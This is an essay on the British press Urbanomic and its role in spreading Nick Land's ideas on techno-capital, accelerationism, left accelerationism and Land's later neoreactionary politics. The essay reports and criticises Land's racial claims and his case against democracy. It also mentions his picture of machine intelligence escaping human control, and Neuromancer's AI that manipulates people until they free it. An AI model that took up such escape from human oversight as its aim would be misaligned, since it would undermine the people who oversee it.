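# Urbanomic's influence on accelerationism and effective accelerationism

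## Nick Land's theory of capital and the founding of Urbanomic, 1992 to 2010

Accelerationism is a family of views that people should push the changes driven by capitalism and technology further instead of resisting them. Its branches disagree about who or what should benefit, and its defenders have included both socialists and opponents of democracy. Since 2022, a movement that began on Twitter has used the name effective accelerationism (e/acc) to demand that companies build artificial intelligence as fast as possible with little regulation.

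Much of the vocabulary that accelerationism and effective accelerationism share comes from the British philosopher Nick Land. In the 1990s Land described technology and markets as one self-reinforcing process, techno-capital, which builds ever more capable machines and escapes human control. Urbanomic, a small British philosophy press, republished his scattered writings in 2011 and published a reader on the accelerationism debate in 2014. Its founder, Maya B. Kronic, had belonged to the group around Land at the University of Warwick. Land's ideas also spread through talks, blogs and friendships, so we cannot tell from the order of events how much the books mattered.

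### Warwick, the CCRU and Urbanomic

Land taught philosophy at Warwick from 1987 to 1998, according to The Awl's *The Darkness Before the Right*. His one academic book, *The Thirst for Annihilation* (1992), is about the French writer Georges Bataille. RealClearBooks' *Silicon Valley’s Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher* (2026), an extract from a *New Yorker* profile, says he had a cult following and an erratic teaching style. At a conference in 1996, he lay on the floor and recited cut-up poetry in what one listener called a "demon voice", while jungle, a fast, bass-heavy dance music, played behind him.

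The Cybernetic Culture Research Unit (CCRU) formed at Warwick in 1995 around Land and Sadie Plant, a theorist of technology and feminism. Its members read French philosophy alongside cyberpunk novels, horror stories and club music, and wrote in a style that mixed them all. After Plant left the university, Land became the dominant figure. A playful essay on Urbanomic's website describes the university ejecting the CCRU from the philosophy department in 1997, and Spike Art Magazine repeats the story that, according to Warwick's official records, the group never existed. Land resigned his lectureship in 1998, and the CCRU continued outside the university for a few more years.

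Kronic was a member of the group until 1998. The first series of its pamphlet *Abstract Culture* (1997) opened with Land's essay "Meltdown" and included "Pomophobia", which Kronic wrote with Mark Fisher, later a well-known critic. Kronic co-edited a small magazine, *\*\*\*collapse*, in 1995 and 1996, and revived the title in 2006 for *Collapse*, a journal that published work by philosophers alongside work by scientists and artists. Kronic published all of this as Robin Mackay and has since taken the name Maya B. Kronic.

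Urbanomic's founding is best dated to 2006, when the first volume of its journal, *Collapse*, appeared. Some accounts give 2009 as the year Kronic became its editor and publisher, but that is too late for the founding, because the novelist Hari Kunzru was already recommending Urbanomic's *Collapse* to BBC listeners in December 2008.

### The techno-capital thesis

"Meltdown" is the closest Land came to laying out his theory as a numbered argument. According to Monoskop, an online archive of writing on art and media, he first gave it as a talk at Warwick's Virtual Futures conference in May 1994, before the CCRU existed. The text opens with a compressed history of the modern world in which "Earth is captured by a technocapital singularity". By singularity, Land means a point at which change becomes so fast that nobody can foresee what comes after it. His story rests on five claims, which he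 supports very unevenly.

Land took the idea that capitalism dissolves old social forms from *Anti-Oedipus* (1972), by the philosopher Gilles Deleuze and the psychoanalyst Félix Guattari. They called this breakup of fixed customs, ties and institutions deterritorialization. For instance, when a village's fields go up for sale and its young people leave to earn wages, kinship and custom stop deciding who works where.

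Land argued for this claim in an early essay called "Kant, Capital and Incest". Immanuel Kant held that the mind can only take in new sensations through forms it already has. Land saw the same arrangement in the relation between capital and labour. Capital depends on workers from outside its own society but absorbs them only on terms fixed beforehand. His model case was apartheid South Africa, which drew black workers into its economy while confining them to separate territories. Verso Books' *On Nick Land* likewise finds the link in the forms, which stay fixed while the material passing through them varies. The comparison is ingenious, but a resemblance between a theory of knowledge and an economy does not show how the economy will develop.

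Land argues that modern capitalism runs on positive feedback, a loop in which a change produces more of the same change. In his account, profits pay for machines, machines raise output, and output brings in profits for better machines. A thermostat does the opposite and cancels changes. Suppose a system is 8 units away from its resting point. If each round halves the deviation, it goes 8, 4, 2, 1 and dies away. If each round adds half as much again, it goes 8, 12, 18, 27 and reaches about 461 after ten rounds. In general, the deviation after *n* rounds is 8 × *k*ⁿ, which shrinks if the multiplier *k* is below 1 and grows if *k* is above 1, as Land claims it is for modern capitalism.

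Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, treated runaway loops mainly as faults that a good controller should suppress. In their essay "Cyberpositive" (1994), Plant and Land accused Wiener of building a science of stability that shut out the future. They also objected to treating positive feedback as only growth along an unchanging scale, as in the numerical example above. In their view, a real runaway changes the system so much that the old units no longer apply.

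Land once gave this acceleration a timescale. "Meltdown" lists the thresholds of modern history: 1500, 1756, 1884, 1948, 1980, 1996, 2004, 2008, 2010 and 2011. The gaps between them are 256, 128, 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 years. Because each gap is half the one before, the remaining gaps add up to one more year, and infinitely many thresholds fall before 2012. The end date therefore follows from the choice of a halving series, not from economic history. Many loops in nature run away for a time and then hit a limit. Land asserts that this one does not, but he offers no measurement showing that the multiplier stays above 1.

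**The process amounts to growing machine intelligence.** "Meltdown" makes an economic argument for this. Employers count human activity as a wage cost, so they always have a reason to replace it with equipment, first for muscle and later for perception and judgement. As every firm does this, skills move from people into machines. Land also correctly expected the surprises in AI to come from connectionist systems, meaning neural networks that learn. He dismissed expert systems, the rule-following programs then common in AI, as caged by their databases.

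But Land's claims go beyond automation. He writes of markets that "learn to manufacture intelligence", and of capital itself as a thing that thinks, for which humanity is "a problem, drag". A price system does process information that no single trader has, but that doesn't amount to having aims or planning an escape. Land relies on images to make the larger claim. His favourite comes from William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* (1984), in which the owners of an AI have deliberately split it in two, and it manipulates the human characters until they free it.

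Land argues that human institutions can only slow capital. He groups states, families, laws, moral codes and the stable self under the name "Human Security System". In his account, politics is always a belated attempt to regain control. He applies this to the left as much as to the right, and accuses socialists of defending nation and community against the market.

This is the least defended of the five claims. In k-punk's *Nihilism without negativity* (2008), Fisher asked whether capital without its restraints was "anything more than a fantasy". He suggested that capitalism may consist in the tension between dissolving things and holding them back. Contracts need courts, and workers need households that raise them. If these restraints are part of what drives capitalism, removing them would produce something other than a faster capitalism, and Land does not explain what that would be.

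In Land's theory, the future already shapes the present. Kritik Bakış's *Silicon Valley’s Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher*, another reprint from the *New Yorker* profile, quotes his 1993 description of capitalism as "an invasion from the future". The CCRU later named the mechanism "hyperstition", a fiction that helps to make itself real by changing how people act. Hyperstition is another form of positive feedback, working through people's beliefs. For example, a novel about cyberspace excites programmers and investors, who build something a little like it, which makes the next such novel seem more believable.

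The modest version of this idea is unobjectionable, since expectations plainly influence investment and careers. Land also held a much stronger view, modelled on the *Terminator* films, that the future acts on the past to bring itself about, but he gives no mechanism for this. In their introduction to Land's *Fanged Noumena* (2011), Urbanomic's collection of the essays, Kronic and the philosopher Ray Brassier treat the 2012 deadline as partly a performance, a piece of hype meant to have effects. This is convenient for hyperstition's inventors, because a forecast made in that spirit is hard to prove wrong, but it also gives readers little reason to believe the forecast.

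### The break with Deleuze and Guattari

In the most famous passage of *Anti-Oedipus*, Deleuze and Guattari ask whether a revolutionary should withdraw from the world market, as the economist Samir Amin advised poor countries to do, or whether it would be better to go further into it and, in words they borrowed from Friedrich Nietzsche, "accelerate the process". Land copied the passage into "Meltdown". In *Malign Velocities*, the cultural theorist Benjamin Noys (2014), a persistent critic of Land, stresses that the passage's purpose was anti-capitalist and reads it as a plan to push capitalism into its own breakdown.

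Deleuze and Guattari also held that capitalism rebuilds limits as fast as it removes them, driving desire back into the family and the state. In *A Thousand Plateaus* (1980), they warned that tearing down structures too suddenly might lead to collapse or fascism. Land thought they had lost their nerve. Kronic and Brassier trace the disagreement to Nazism, which Deleuze and Guattari saw as the release of a suicidal urge and Land saw as a defence of race and tradition against dissolution. Land concluded that dissolution did not need to be restrained, even if it destroyed the organisms and societies it passed through.

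In his early essays, Land looked forward to a revolution, led by women, that would free trade and migration from nationalism, racism and patriarchy. In later ones, he treated capitalism as needing no successor. He wrote, "Whatever you want, capitalism is the most reliable way to get it," some years before he turned to openly anti-democratic politics.

Land had come to believe that all organised matter, down to cells and rocks, is a form of suppression. Kronic and Brassier, who admired his essays enough to republish them, asked why capitalism, alone among organised things, should be able to undo that suppression. They found no answer in the texts, and described his commitment to capitalism's endless inventiveness as something no evidence could refute.

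### A critic's word

Noys, not Land, named this position accelerationism, and he meant it as a criticism. He had come across the work of Land and the CCRU in the early 1990s, while writing a thesis on Bataille, and he first called it "Deleuzian Thatcherism".

Sources disagree about when the word "accelerationism" was coined. *Accelerated Times?*, a statement by Noys's employer, the University of Chichester, for Britain's national research assessment, says that Noys coined it in his 2010 book *The Persistence of the Negative*. David Cunningham's *A Marxist heresy?* (2015) says the same. Xenogothic's *Nowhere Fast* (2023) says that bloggers coined it in the late 2000s.

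Noys was using the word "accelerationism" in public by October 2008, before the 2010 book gave it a formal definition. Monoskop lists a post by him called "Accelerationism" from that month. On 20 October, Fisher's blog quoted "Leniency", who had called a 1974 work by the philosopher Jean-François Lyotard "the book of accelerationism", and Eurozine's *Benjamin Noys* identifies the Leniency blog as Noys's. The Chichester statement acknowledges that blog debates had informed the 2010 definition. The word itself is older, and Noys later realised that he had met it in Roger Zelazny's science-fiction novel *Lord of Light* (1967).

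The definition covers three French books of the 1970s: *Anti-Oedipus*, Lyotard's *Libidinal Economy* and Jean Baudrillard's *Symbolic Exchange and Death*. Noys thought all three shared the idea that capitalism produces the forces that will dissolve it, so radicals should intensify capitalism: "the worse the better". He objected that this idea turns exhausting and insecure work into a thrill and offers the people doing it no way out.

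The word "accelerationism", the criticism of it and the first attempt at a left-wing version were all in circulation before Urbanomic published its collection of Land's essays in 2011. In 2014, Noys listed the republication of those essays among the things that had led him to the term, but he must have misremembered the order of events, since his post appeared in 2008. Fisher's post that year replied to another blogger, Alex Williams, whose position Fisher called "something like a left Landianism".

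### Finding Land before 2011

Land's essays circulated among few people. "Circuitries" appeared in 1992 in *Pli*, a philosophy journal produced at Warwick, "Cyberpositive" appeared in a 1994 anthology from the edges of the art world, and "Meltdown" appeared in the CCRU's own pamphlets. His only book from a large academic publisher was on Bataille, and it gives little idea of his later work. Kronic and Brassier wrote that the essays had "languished in near-obscurity" and that academic philosophers had more or less forgotten Land, while artists and writers kept reading him.

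The editors had a reason to stress the neglect, since they were introducing a new collection, and they somewhat overstated it. The CCRU had put "Meltdown" on its website, where anyone who knew the title could read it for free. Newcomers lacked a list of the titles and some idea of how the pieces fitted together. Fisher, who had been at Warwick, could supply both from memory. Land was by then living in Shanghai, where he published a guidebook to the World Expo in 2010.

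## How Urbanomic's books brought Land back into print, 2011 to 2019

In March 2011 Urbanomic and Sequence Press, a small New York publisher, collected thirty of Land's pieces in a single paperback, *Fanged Noumena: Collected Writings 1987–2007*. Kronic and Brassier edited it. Newcomers no longer had to know which old journals and web pages to look for, and the book included some work that had never appeared in print.

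### Editions and distribution

The first edition of Land's collection, a run of 1,000 numbered copies, has sold out. A second edition followed in January 2012. Urbanomic's page for the book also lists a fourth edition in April 2017 and a fifth in June 2018, while Sequence Press lists a seventh in 2019. Urbanomic's catalogue still dates the book to June 2018, so Sequence's listing is the only source for the seventh edition.

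Neither publisher's listing includes sales figures, and a small press can call a modest reprint a new edition. Still, new editions began to appear faster. The fourth came out more than five years after the second, and the seventh less than three years after the fourth. By then magazines were writing about Land's politics. In June 2017 the media theorist McKenzie Wark wrote for Verso Books that, of the thinkers missing from Wark's survey *General Intellects*, Land was one of those readers asked about most often. His notoriety probably helped sell the book, so the later editions are a poor measure of how much the book had made him known.

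Urbanomic's *Announcement* (2018), dated 18 September, said that the MIT Press would distribute all of Urbanomic's books worldwide from October. Central Books had been a distributor for Urbanomic since 2013. Urbanomic expected the move to put its titles in many more bookshops, especially outside Europe, and to free its staff from logistics and some of the marketing. It kept control of choosing and editing the books. The agreement came ten years after Noys and other bloggers began arguing about accelerationism, so it could have helped Land reach only later readers.

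### The editors' case for Land

Kronic and Brassier knew that some philosophers would have preferred to leave Land forgotten. They wanted to end the "near-obscurity" of his essays and correct the impression readers got from his one academic book. But their main reason was that they thought his writing was brilliant, and in their introduction to the essays they praise its "severe abstraction and scabrous wit".

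They also wanted readers to take him seriously as a philosopher. The collection opens with his essay on Kant and capital, and "Meltdown" comes seventeenth. The introduction puts Kant at the centre of Land's thought and discusses at length "Delighted to Death", an essay about Kant's theory of the sublime.

Kant explained why people enjoy things that overwhelm them, such as a storm at sea. The imagination cannot take in the whole scene, and its failure makes us aware of our reason, which can think about infinity even though we cannot picture it. The discomfort then turns into delight. For Kant, the storm reveals a faculty of reason that was already there. In Land's reading, people first had to beat down their animal impulses, and reason is the product of that violence. If reason's authority were as secure as Kant believed, Land asks, "why all the guns?" He connects the pleasure of seeing the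 senses defeated with Protestant self-denial, and self-denial with the work discipline that capital requires. The reading is original, although a violent origin would not show that reason is unreliable now.

Land found Kant's theory of artistic genius more useful. Kant thought that a genius creates without being able to state the rules, because nature works through the artist. Land concluded that creation, and eventually thinking, belongs to matter and not to a human subject. Wark highlights his blunt version of this claim, that thought is "something that matter can do". This claim leads toward the techno-capital thesis. If matter can think without a person, a market might be able to think too, though Land still has to show that markets do.

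Kronic and Brassier present Land's use of Deleuze and Guattari as equally rigorous. They complain that academics were treating Deleuze and Guattari's work as history of philosophy or cultural theory, whereas Land applied their concepts to technology and economics. He also removed the vitalism that Deleuze and Guattari had taken from Henri Bergson, the idea of a creative force in life, and kept a machinery that tends towards death.

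The editors also made a more topical claim, that Land had anticipated Quentin Meillassoux's attack on "correlationism", the assumption that whatever lies outside the mind must conform to it. Meillassoux's *After Finitude* was then a recent book, and Brassier, one of the editors, had translated it into English. The claim presented Land as the forerunner of a current debate.

Brassier, though, had criticised Land at a one-day symposium at Goldsmiths, University of London, in 2010. Xenogothic's *XG Reading Group 2.2* (2021) goes through the argument. In Land's theory, capital drives human beings, and our sense of choosing is a by-product, so it is unclear what telling anyone to accelerate the process could mean. Brassier asked, "under what conditions could you will the impossibility of willing?" Land had suggested an answer in an early essay, where he wrote that revolution is "not a duty but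 a surrender". But people can choose whether to surrender, so the same problem arises.

### The memoir and the CCRU's writings

In 2012 Kronic published a memoir, "Nick Land: An Experiment in Inhumanism", with the art publisher Divus. FoAM's *nick land*, a page of notes, quotes a passage where Kronic explains that Land's experiments went beyond writing. Land was looking for a signal from outside human self-regard. He did not expect to find one by endlessly criticising philosophical texts, so he gave up normal academic method altogether.

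According to The Paris End, Land had graduate students take acronyms from the chapter titles of *A Thousand Plateaus* and turn them into diagrams by marking the letters' positions on a keyboard. Kronic remembers this as "a good experiment". In a later interview with Haworth, in *Towards a Transcendental Deduction of Jungle*, Kronic describes Land as an open, curious teacher who talked to undergraduates in the bar, but also recalls an "extreme number mania period" that was worrying to watch. Kronic warns there that these memories may not be accurate.

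Pelotas Rios (2025), in *Nick Land for A Queer Accelerationism!*, cites the memoir for Land's remark that his early essays belonged to "another life", one he associated with amphetamines. Land was therefore distancing himself from these texts just as Urbanomic was finding new readers for them.

Urbanomic then republished the CCRU's work, as it had Land's. Ccru's 384-page *Writings 1997–2003* came out in 2017, and at least one book-search site lists the MIT Press as its publisher. Time Spiral Press had published the collection first, and Triple Ampersand reviewed that edition with some surprise that it existed. Urbanomic describes its volume in the group's own style, as a record of "Lemurian" time-sorcery and of a diagram of numbers called the Numogram. *Fanged Noumena* already contained Land's main essays on capital, so this book did more to preserve hyperstition and the mythology around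 it.

### How the Reader builds a tradition

In 2013 Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams published a manifesto that tried to turn accelerationism into a programme for the left. Kronic, still working as Robin Mackay, and the philosopher Armen Avanessian then collected its precursors in an anthology, *#Accelerate: The Accelerationist Reader*, which Urbanomic and the Berlin publisher Merve published in May 2014. Mackay and Avanessian (2014) call accelerationism a "political heresy", which holds that the only radical response to capitalism is to speed up its uprooting effects.

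The 536-page Reader is arranged roughly by date. It begins with Karl Marx's "Fragment on Machines", notes from the 1850s that describe workers' skills passing into machinery and the workers becoming its attendants. It then turns to *Erewhon* (1872), Samuel Butler's satirical novel about a people who destroyed their machines for fear that the machines would evolve. The next texts are "The Machine Process" (1904), by the economist Thorstein Veblen, and a piece by the feminist Shulamith Firestone, who wanted to unite scientific and artistic invention.

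The next contributors to Mackay and Avanessian's anthology are the French writers of the 1970s, including Deleuze and Guattari, Lyotard and Jacques Camatte. The novelist J. G. Ballard comes next, followed by Land, Plant and the CCRU from the 1990s. The list ends with Fisher, Srnicek and Williams, and a group of recent philosophers and artists.

Most of these writers never called themselves accelerationists, and some would have objected to the name. Camatte thought people should abandon the world capital had made rather than speed it up. But when their texts are printed in sequence under a single title, they look like stages of one argument leading from Marx to 2013.

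Kronic told Jiménez de Cisneros in *The Accelerationist Vertigo (II)* that the editors had built this sequence to show how each new accelerationism kept some features of the earlier ones and rejected others. They also wanted to ask whether accelerationism could be a coherent position at all.

The publisher's description of Urbanomic's *#Accelerate* (2014) on Apple Books shows the approach Urbanomic took. It starts the story with Land, Plant and the CCRU in the 1990s, then works backwards. The book's "central sequence" sits between Marx and the recent writers. Kronic had belonged to the Warwick group where this history begins.

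David Cunningham's *A Marxist heresy?*, published in Radical Philosophy, gives a different account of the book's purpose. It argues that the older texts mainly supply a prehistory for Srnicek and Williams's manifesto, and that the editors present most of the recent contributors as its fellow travellers. This describes much of the book well, but it doesn't explain Land's place in it. Besides his work from the 1990s, the Reader prints a later piece by him near the end (pages 511 to 520). In it he embraces the runaway growth of capital and rejects attempts to restrain it, which is hard to fit into the prehistory of a socialist manifesto. Kronic and Avanessian treated Land as a participant in the argument as well as a precursor.

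Cunningham also noticed that the Reader contains nothing by Noys, who was by then accelerationism's main opponent. Noys gave his own history of accelerationism in *Malign Velocities* the same year. The book opens with "War Machines", according to Collective Ink's table of contents, a chapter on the Futurists, the avant-garde artists who celebrated speed. The next chapter, "Communist Accelerationism", covers the Bolsheviks' enthusiasm for factory discipline. Noys's history and the Reader's converge only in 1970s France.

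The writer Ed Berger, in a comment that Xenogothic reposted, proposed starting the history of accelerationism with Pierre Klossowski's *Nietzsche and the Vicious Circle* instead. Berger traces the phrase "accelerate the process" to Nietzsche's late manuscripts, which Klossowski edited for a French edition in the 1960s and whose idea he then made central to his book. Klossowski is not among the Reader's contributors. Accelerationism looks like a neglected part of the left if its history starts with Marx and Firestone, and like a taste for violence if it starts with the Futurists, though all these histories rest on real texts.

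At least one early reviewer, JJ Charlesworth of ArtReview, took the Reader in the first way. He found Mackay and Avanessian's collection refreshing because it was "a 'left' project for the future". The mood had changed by January 2017, when the book appeared on libcom, an online library of radical texts. libcom's *#ACCELERATE* (2017) carries an editor's note warning that Land and some other accelerationists were close to the far right.

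### Did *Fanged Noumena* start the new accelerationism?

In the 2014 interview with Jiménez de Cisneros, Kronic first said that accelerationism had revived interest in Land and the CCRU. Kronic then wondered whether it had "worked the other way around", since having Land's texts available "probably had an effect" on the new accelerationism.

The debate was under way before *Fanged Noumena* was published, so the book cannot have started it. Noys and Williams were blogging about these ideas in 2008. In November 2009 the music critic Simon Reynolds publicly posted his profile of the CCRU in *Renegade Academia* (Reynolds 2009), and "Meltdown" had long been online. Eurozine dates Noys's *The Persistence of the Negative*, which criticizes accelerationism, to September 2010, six months before *Fanged Noumena*.

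Xenogothic calls the Goldsmiths symposium the first public event on accelerationism. Its speakers included Noys, Fisher, Brassier, Srnicek and Williams. Srnicek and Williams, who later wrote the manifesto, were therefore discussing accelerationism in public before they could have bought Urbanomic's book.

But the symposium took place partly because *Fanged Noumena* and Noys's book were forthcoming. Kronic and Brassier's project was shaping the discussion before publication, and Brassier was there to argue about it. The printed volume probably mattered less to these first readers than the people preparing it.

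The book made more difference to readers outside that group. In May 2011, two months after publication, Fisher wrote about Land for the style magazine *Dazed & Confused*, which brought Land to readers well beyond philosophy blogs. The book also gave academics a fixed text to cite. Guariento (2017) wrote in an Italian journal that the collection had made a proper textual study of Land possible, and Wark's essay cites page numbers from the collection whenever it quotes Land. Pelotas Rios credits *Fanged Noumena* with giving momentum to the effort to reclaim "accelerationism" as a positive word. That is plausible, but Pelotas Rios was writing fourteen years later, and Williams had begun a left-wing version of accelerationism before the book existed.

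Urbanomic credits Land's collection with bringing him "a new generation of readers". Many of them may never have bought the book, which Mars Review of Books says "circulated widely online". In *Cyberphilosophy* (Ilnicki, 2013), the Polish reviewer Rafał Ilnicki writes that he came across Land through an internet search, then read the collection and found it intellectually unsatisfying.

Land's politics also brought him readers. In Prospect's *Nick Land* (2017), one of his former doctoral students recalls hearing nothing of him for years after he left Warwick. The student was astonished when Land resurfaced as one of the bloggers said to have influenced Donald Trump's adviser Steve Bannon, rather than for *Fanged Noumena*.

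## Left accelerationism and Land's neoreactionary turn, 2012 to 2021

Land set out his anti-democratic politics online in 2012. On 14 May 2013, the website Critical Legal Thinking published Srnicek and Williams's *#ACCELERATE MANIFESTO for an Accelerationist Politics*, which answered Land's older work from the left. Urbanomic was not involved in the first publication of either text. Kronic and Avanessian reprinted the manifesto in the Reader in 2014, along with a new essay by Land that rejected its main idea.

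### The 2013 manifesto

The manifesto grew out of the 2008 financial crisis and the failure of the protests that followed. In Salemy, Srnicek and Williams's *Speed Trials* (2015), a published conversation, Williams recalls attending a 2009 conference in London where eminent communist philosophers had no strategy for capitalism's worst crisis in seventy years. Srnicek had seen student occupations and Occupy London at first hand, and wanted to know why nothing had changed when so many people had mobilised.

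They blamed what they called folk politics, the left's preference for local projects, direct action and leaderless assemblies. They argued that financial markets and the climate system span the planet, so a camp in a city square cannot change how they work. Tactics also become less effective as opponents learn to counter them.

Srnicek and Williams wanted the left to take over the technology that capitalism had built. They argued that a machine or network need not stay capitalist just because a capitalist firm made it, and called the existing infrastructure "a springboard to launch towards post-capitalism". For instance, a retailer's demand-forecasting software might help a public health service distribute medicines. Kronic defended this reasoning in the 2014 interview with Jiménez de Cisneros, saying that condemning a thing for its origins is a genetic fallacy.

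They also argued that capitalism had begun to hold technology back. Firms fought over patents and sold slightly better gadgets, while the three-hour working day that the economist John Maynard Keynes forecast in 1930 had not arrived. They thought a different economy would need planning, supported by economic models, network analysis and large data sets. Their favourite precedent was Project Cybersyn, in which Chile's socialist government tried to coordinate state industry by computer in the early 1970s.

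Srnicek and Williams set three goals. They wanted institutions that would develop new economic ideas, as the Mont Pelerin Society had done for free-market politics, as well as popular control of the media and an alliance of scattered, insecure workers. Progress on each would make the others easier in what they called a positive feedback loop, a favourite mechanism of Land's that they borrowed and applied to a political movement.

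They credited Land with seeing capitalism's dynamism more sharply than anyone, but complained that he "confuses speed with acceleration". In their view, capitalism moves quickly but in a fixed direction, because every innovation must yield a profit. True acceleration would be "navigational", meaning that a society could choose its direction. This fits the definition in physics, where a car turning a corner at a steady speed is accelerating. But most people take the word to mean going faster, and *A Marxist heresy?* objects that speeding up and steering are different things. Cunningham concludes there that the manifesto is really about repurposing, an older Marxist idea that doesn't need the word "acceleration". Wark (2013), in *Critique of the Manifesto for an Accelerationist Politics*, praised its early attention to climate change but likewise found it "a rather old-fashioned text".

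According to *Critique of Accelerationism*, the Italian theorist Franco Berardi objected that acceleration in itself only makes capital stronger. Srnicek and Williams could reply that they never relied on acceleration alone, since they wrote that technology is necessary but "never sufficient without socio-political action".

Repurposing is harder to defend in practice. Kronic, though sympathetic, thought someone would have to study each technology to find out how deeply capitalist relations had shaped it. Medicine deliveries are an easy case, but little of an advertising system built to hold people's attention may be worth keeping once the advertisers have gone. The manifesto contains no such studies. Its best example, Cybersyn, ended with the military coup of 1973, so it shows that socialists could imagine computerised planning but not that it would have worked.

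Critics also accused Srnicek and Williams of wanting rule by experts. The manifesto partly supports this charge, since it defines democracy by its goal, "collective self-mastery", rather than by voting or assemblies, and allows some secrecy and exclusion. In the conversation with Salemy, Williams answered that technocrats adjust an economic system without questioning it, whereas he and Srnicek wanted to replace it. The distinction is fair, but it leaves open how anyone would remove a planner who served the new system badly.

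### Land's reply

Land's essay "Teleoplexy", written for Mackay and Avanessian's Reader, defines acceleration as "the time-structure of capital accumulation", which rules out a socialist version. Land took his reasoning from the Austrian economist Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk, who thought production becomes more powerful as it becomes more roundabout.

Land concluded that technology and capital differ only formally. A fishing net, for example, is both. Suppose a fisherman who catches 5 fish a day by hand lives on savings for ten days while he weaves a net. He gives up 50 fish, but if the net triples his catch to 15 a day, he recovers the loss in five days. He can then use the surplus to build a boat.

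Land coined the word "teleoplexy" for the result of this process. People first make tools for some purpose, but eventually making better tools becomes the purpose. Land held that this tangle of means and ends cannot be distinguished from intelligence. He also admitted that accelerationism would have to measure teleoplexy "or disintegrate trying". Prices are the obvious data, but they shift relative to one another, include bets on the future and respond to people's attempts to predict them. The admission was more candid than anything in "Meltdown", but Land still lacked the measurement his theory had always needed.

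Three years later, Land (2017) made the argument more briefly and aggressively in *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, which the blog Obsolete Capitalism reposted. He wrote that anything able to keep feeding acceleration "will necessarily, or by essence, be capital". He therefore dismissed left accelerationism and called its separation of capitalism from technological progress "wholly artificial".

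This argument depends on two meanings of "capital". If the word means whatever speeds up technology, then a successful socialist economy would contain capital too, and Land would be right by definition. But Srnicek and Williams wanted to abolish wage labour and production for profit, and that definition doesn't show that either must survive. Likewise, the fishing net example shows that tools require saving, but a village could save for a net together and share the catch. Epoch Magazine similarly complains that Land treats a historical tendency as a principle of reality.

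Some critics on the left nevertheless accepted Land's point. Cosmonaut's *The Future is the Past* (2018) cites his introduction to argue that technology and capitalism are inseparable within accelerationism, which makes the left version incoherent.

In 2014 Kronic told Jiménez de Cisneros that left accelerationists had the "very, very difficult task" of finding something other than consumer capitalism to drive progress. Competition and the hope of profit push millions of people to invent things without anyone giving orders. Kronic mentioned open-source software, which people often write without direct payment, as a possible model. Such software shows that people have other motives, but not that those motives could drive a whole economy.

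In "Teleoplexy", Land also conceded that states, companies or research institutions might conceivably abort the runaway growth of machine intelligence, perhaps in the name of "friendly AI". His 2017 essay leaves this out. He allowed that left accelerationists might use the state to do this, though he saw such action only as disruption. If a state can stop the process, politics is more powerful than he usually maintained, and a state might also be able to redirect the process.

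### "The Dark Enlightenment"

By the time Land wrote "Teleoplexy", he had joined neoreaction, an anti-democratic online movement that favours states run like companies. His long essay *The Dark Enlightenment* (2012), published in instalments, gave the movement its other name. It opens with a 2009 online discussion among libertarians, in which the investor Peter Thiel wrote that he no longer believed freedom and democracy were compatible.

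Land's case against democracy starts from incentives. Following the economist Hans-Hermann Hoppe, he compares a king, who owns his country and wants it to keep its value, with an elected politician, who has the use of it for only a few years. The politician gains by spending whatever the next government might otherwise inherit. Voters reward the spending and demand more, which encourages politicians to spend even more. Land believed this cycle consumes the savings on which technological growth depends. Democracy had become his main example of the human institutions that slow capital down.

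Land took his remedy from Curtis Yarvin, a programmer who blogged as Mencius Moldbug. Yarvin proposed "neocameralism", under which a state is a business that owns a country. Shareholders elect a board, and the board hires a chief executive. Residents are customers, who have no vote but may move to a competing state if they dislike the service. Land's slogan for this was "No voice, free exit." Yarvin cited Frederick the Great's Prussia, Hong Kong, Singapore and Dubai as the closest examples. Land also adopted Yarvin's term "the Cathedral" for the universities and media that, in their view, enforce progressive beliefs as a church would.

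The proposal fits Land's older theory. Companies fail when customers leave, and he wanted the same to be true of governments. But he also agreed with Yarvin that nobody can control a sovereign power, so nobody could make the state-company keep its borders open. A company that profits from its residents has a motive to stop the most profitable ones from leaving, and residents with no voice in government could not object. Hoppe's comparison is weak too. Kings have ruined their countries through wars and extravagance, and shareholders who can sell tomorrow may care as little about the distant future as politicians do.

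Much of the essay is about race. Land writes that several East Asian cities are safe because their populations find peaceful behaviour easy, owing to "biological heredity, deep cultural traditions, or some inextricable entanglement of the two". He contrasts these cities with American inner cities, where he says civilisation has collapsed. He also discusses at length an article by the journalist John Derbyshire giving advice to his children. Land says this advice can be summarised, "not entirely unreasonably", as "avoid black people". He calls white flight, the departure of white residents from inner cities, the "spontaneous impulse of dark enlightenment". In comparing the cities, Land gives no way to separate the effects of heredity from those of wealth, policing or the history of segregation.

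Land did not call himself a white nationalist. He describes white nationalism as a black hole and mocks its antisemitic conspiracy theories, but he also credits racist websites with an impressive amount of "credible fact". The essay ends by looking forward to a "bionic horizon", when biotechnology will let populations redesign their inherited nature. In *The Only Thing I Would Impose is Fragmentation*, an interview with Bauer and Tomažin (2017), he again rejected "Blood and Soil" politics as a dead end and defined neoreaction as Yarvin's theory of competing company-states.

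The same interviewers asked Land, whose "Meltdown" features drugged cyberpunk outlaws, how he had come to complain online about rioters and street criminals. After a long silence, Land said that the young tolerate chaos, but that "the party of chaos is suppressed by the party of order", so anyone who wanted acceleration to last needed a programme. Bauer and Tomažin remarked that he sounded like a left accelerationist.

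Urbanomic never published "The Dark Enlightenment" as a book. Imperium Press did so in 2022, and Passage Press collected Land's political blog posts in 2024. Both had already been online for years. In the e-flux essay *On the Unhappy Consciousness of Neoreactionaries*, the philosopher Yuk Hui names Yarvin and Land as neoreaction's main representatives and links both to Thiel.

### Should anyone publish Land?

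Urbanomic published nothing neoreactionary, but that did not settle how it should treat Land, its best-known author. In the interview with Jiménez de Cisneros, Kronic pointed out that no neoreactionary material "appears explicitly" in the Reader, and added that no apology was necessary because the book was meant to present conflicting positions, not to recruit for a movement. Kronic also called the break between left and right accelerationism "slightly over-schematic" and praised both sides for engaging with each other.

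The claim about the Reader is accurate but incomplete. "Teleoplexy" does not mention Yarvin or race, but it lists "social justice", along with central banking and the balance of power, among the devices that stabilise society against change. The Reader contains the theory that led Land to treat democratic politics as an obstacle, though not his programme for replacing democracy.

Kronic went further and said that Land's political ideas "need to be taken seriously, even if they viscerally disgust you". These ideas included government by corporation, the end of the nation state and the choice between voice and exit. Kronic saw neoreaction as a kind of collective fiction whose authors had dropped every standard of decency, and thought the left's disgust only helped it. Kronic warned that powerful people were already invested in these ideas, and that the ideas would matter more as the century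 went on. That forecast was better than the common view in 2014 that neoreactionaries were internet cranks.

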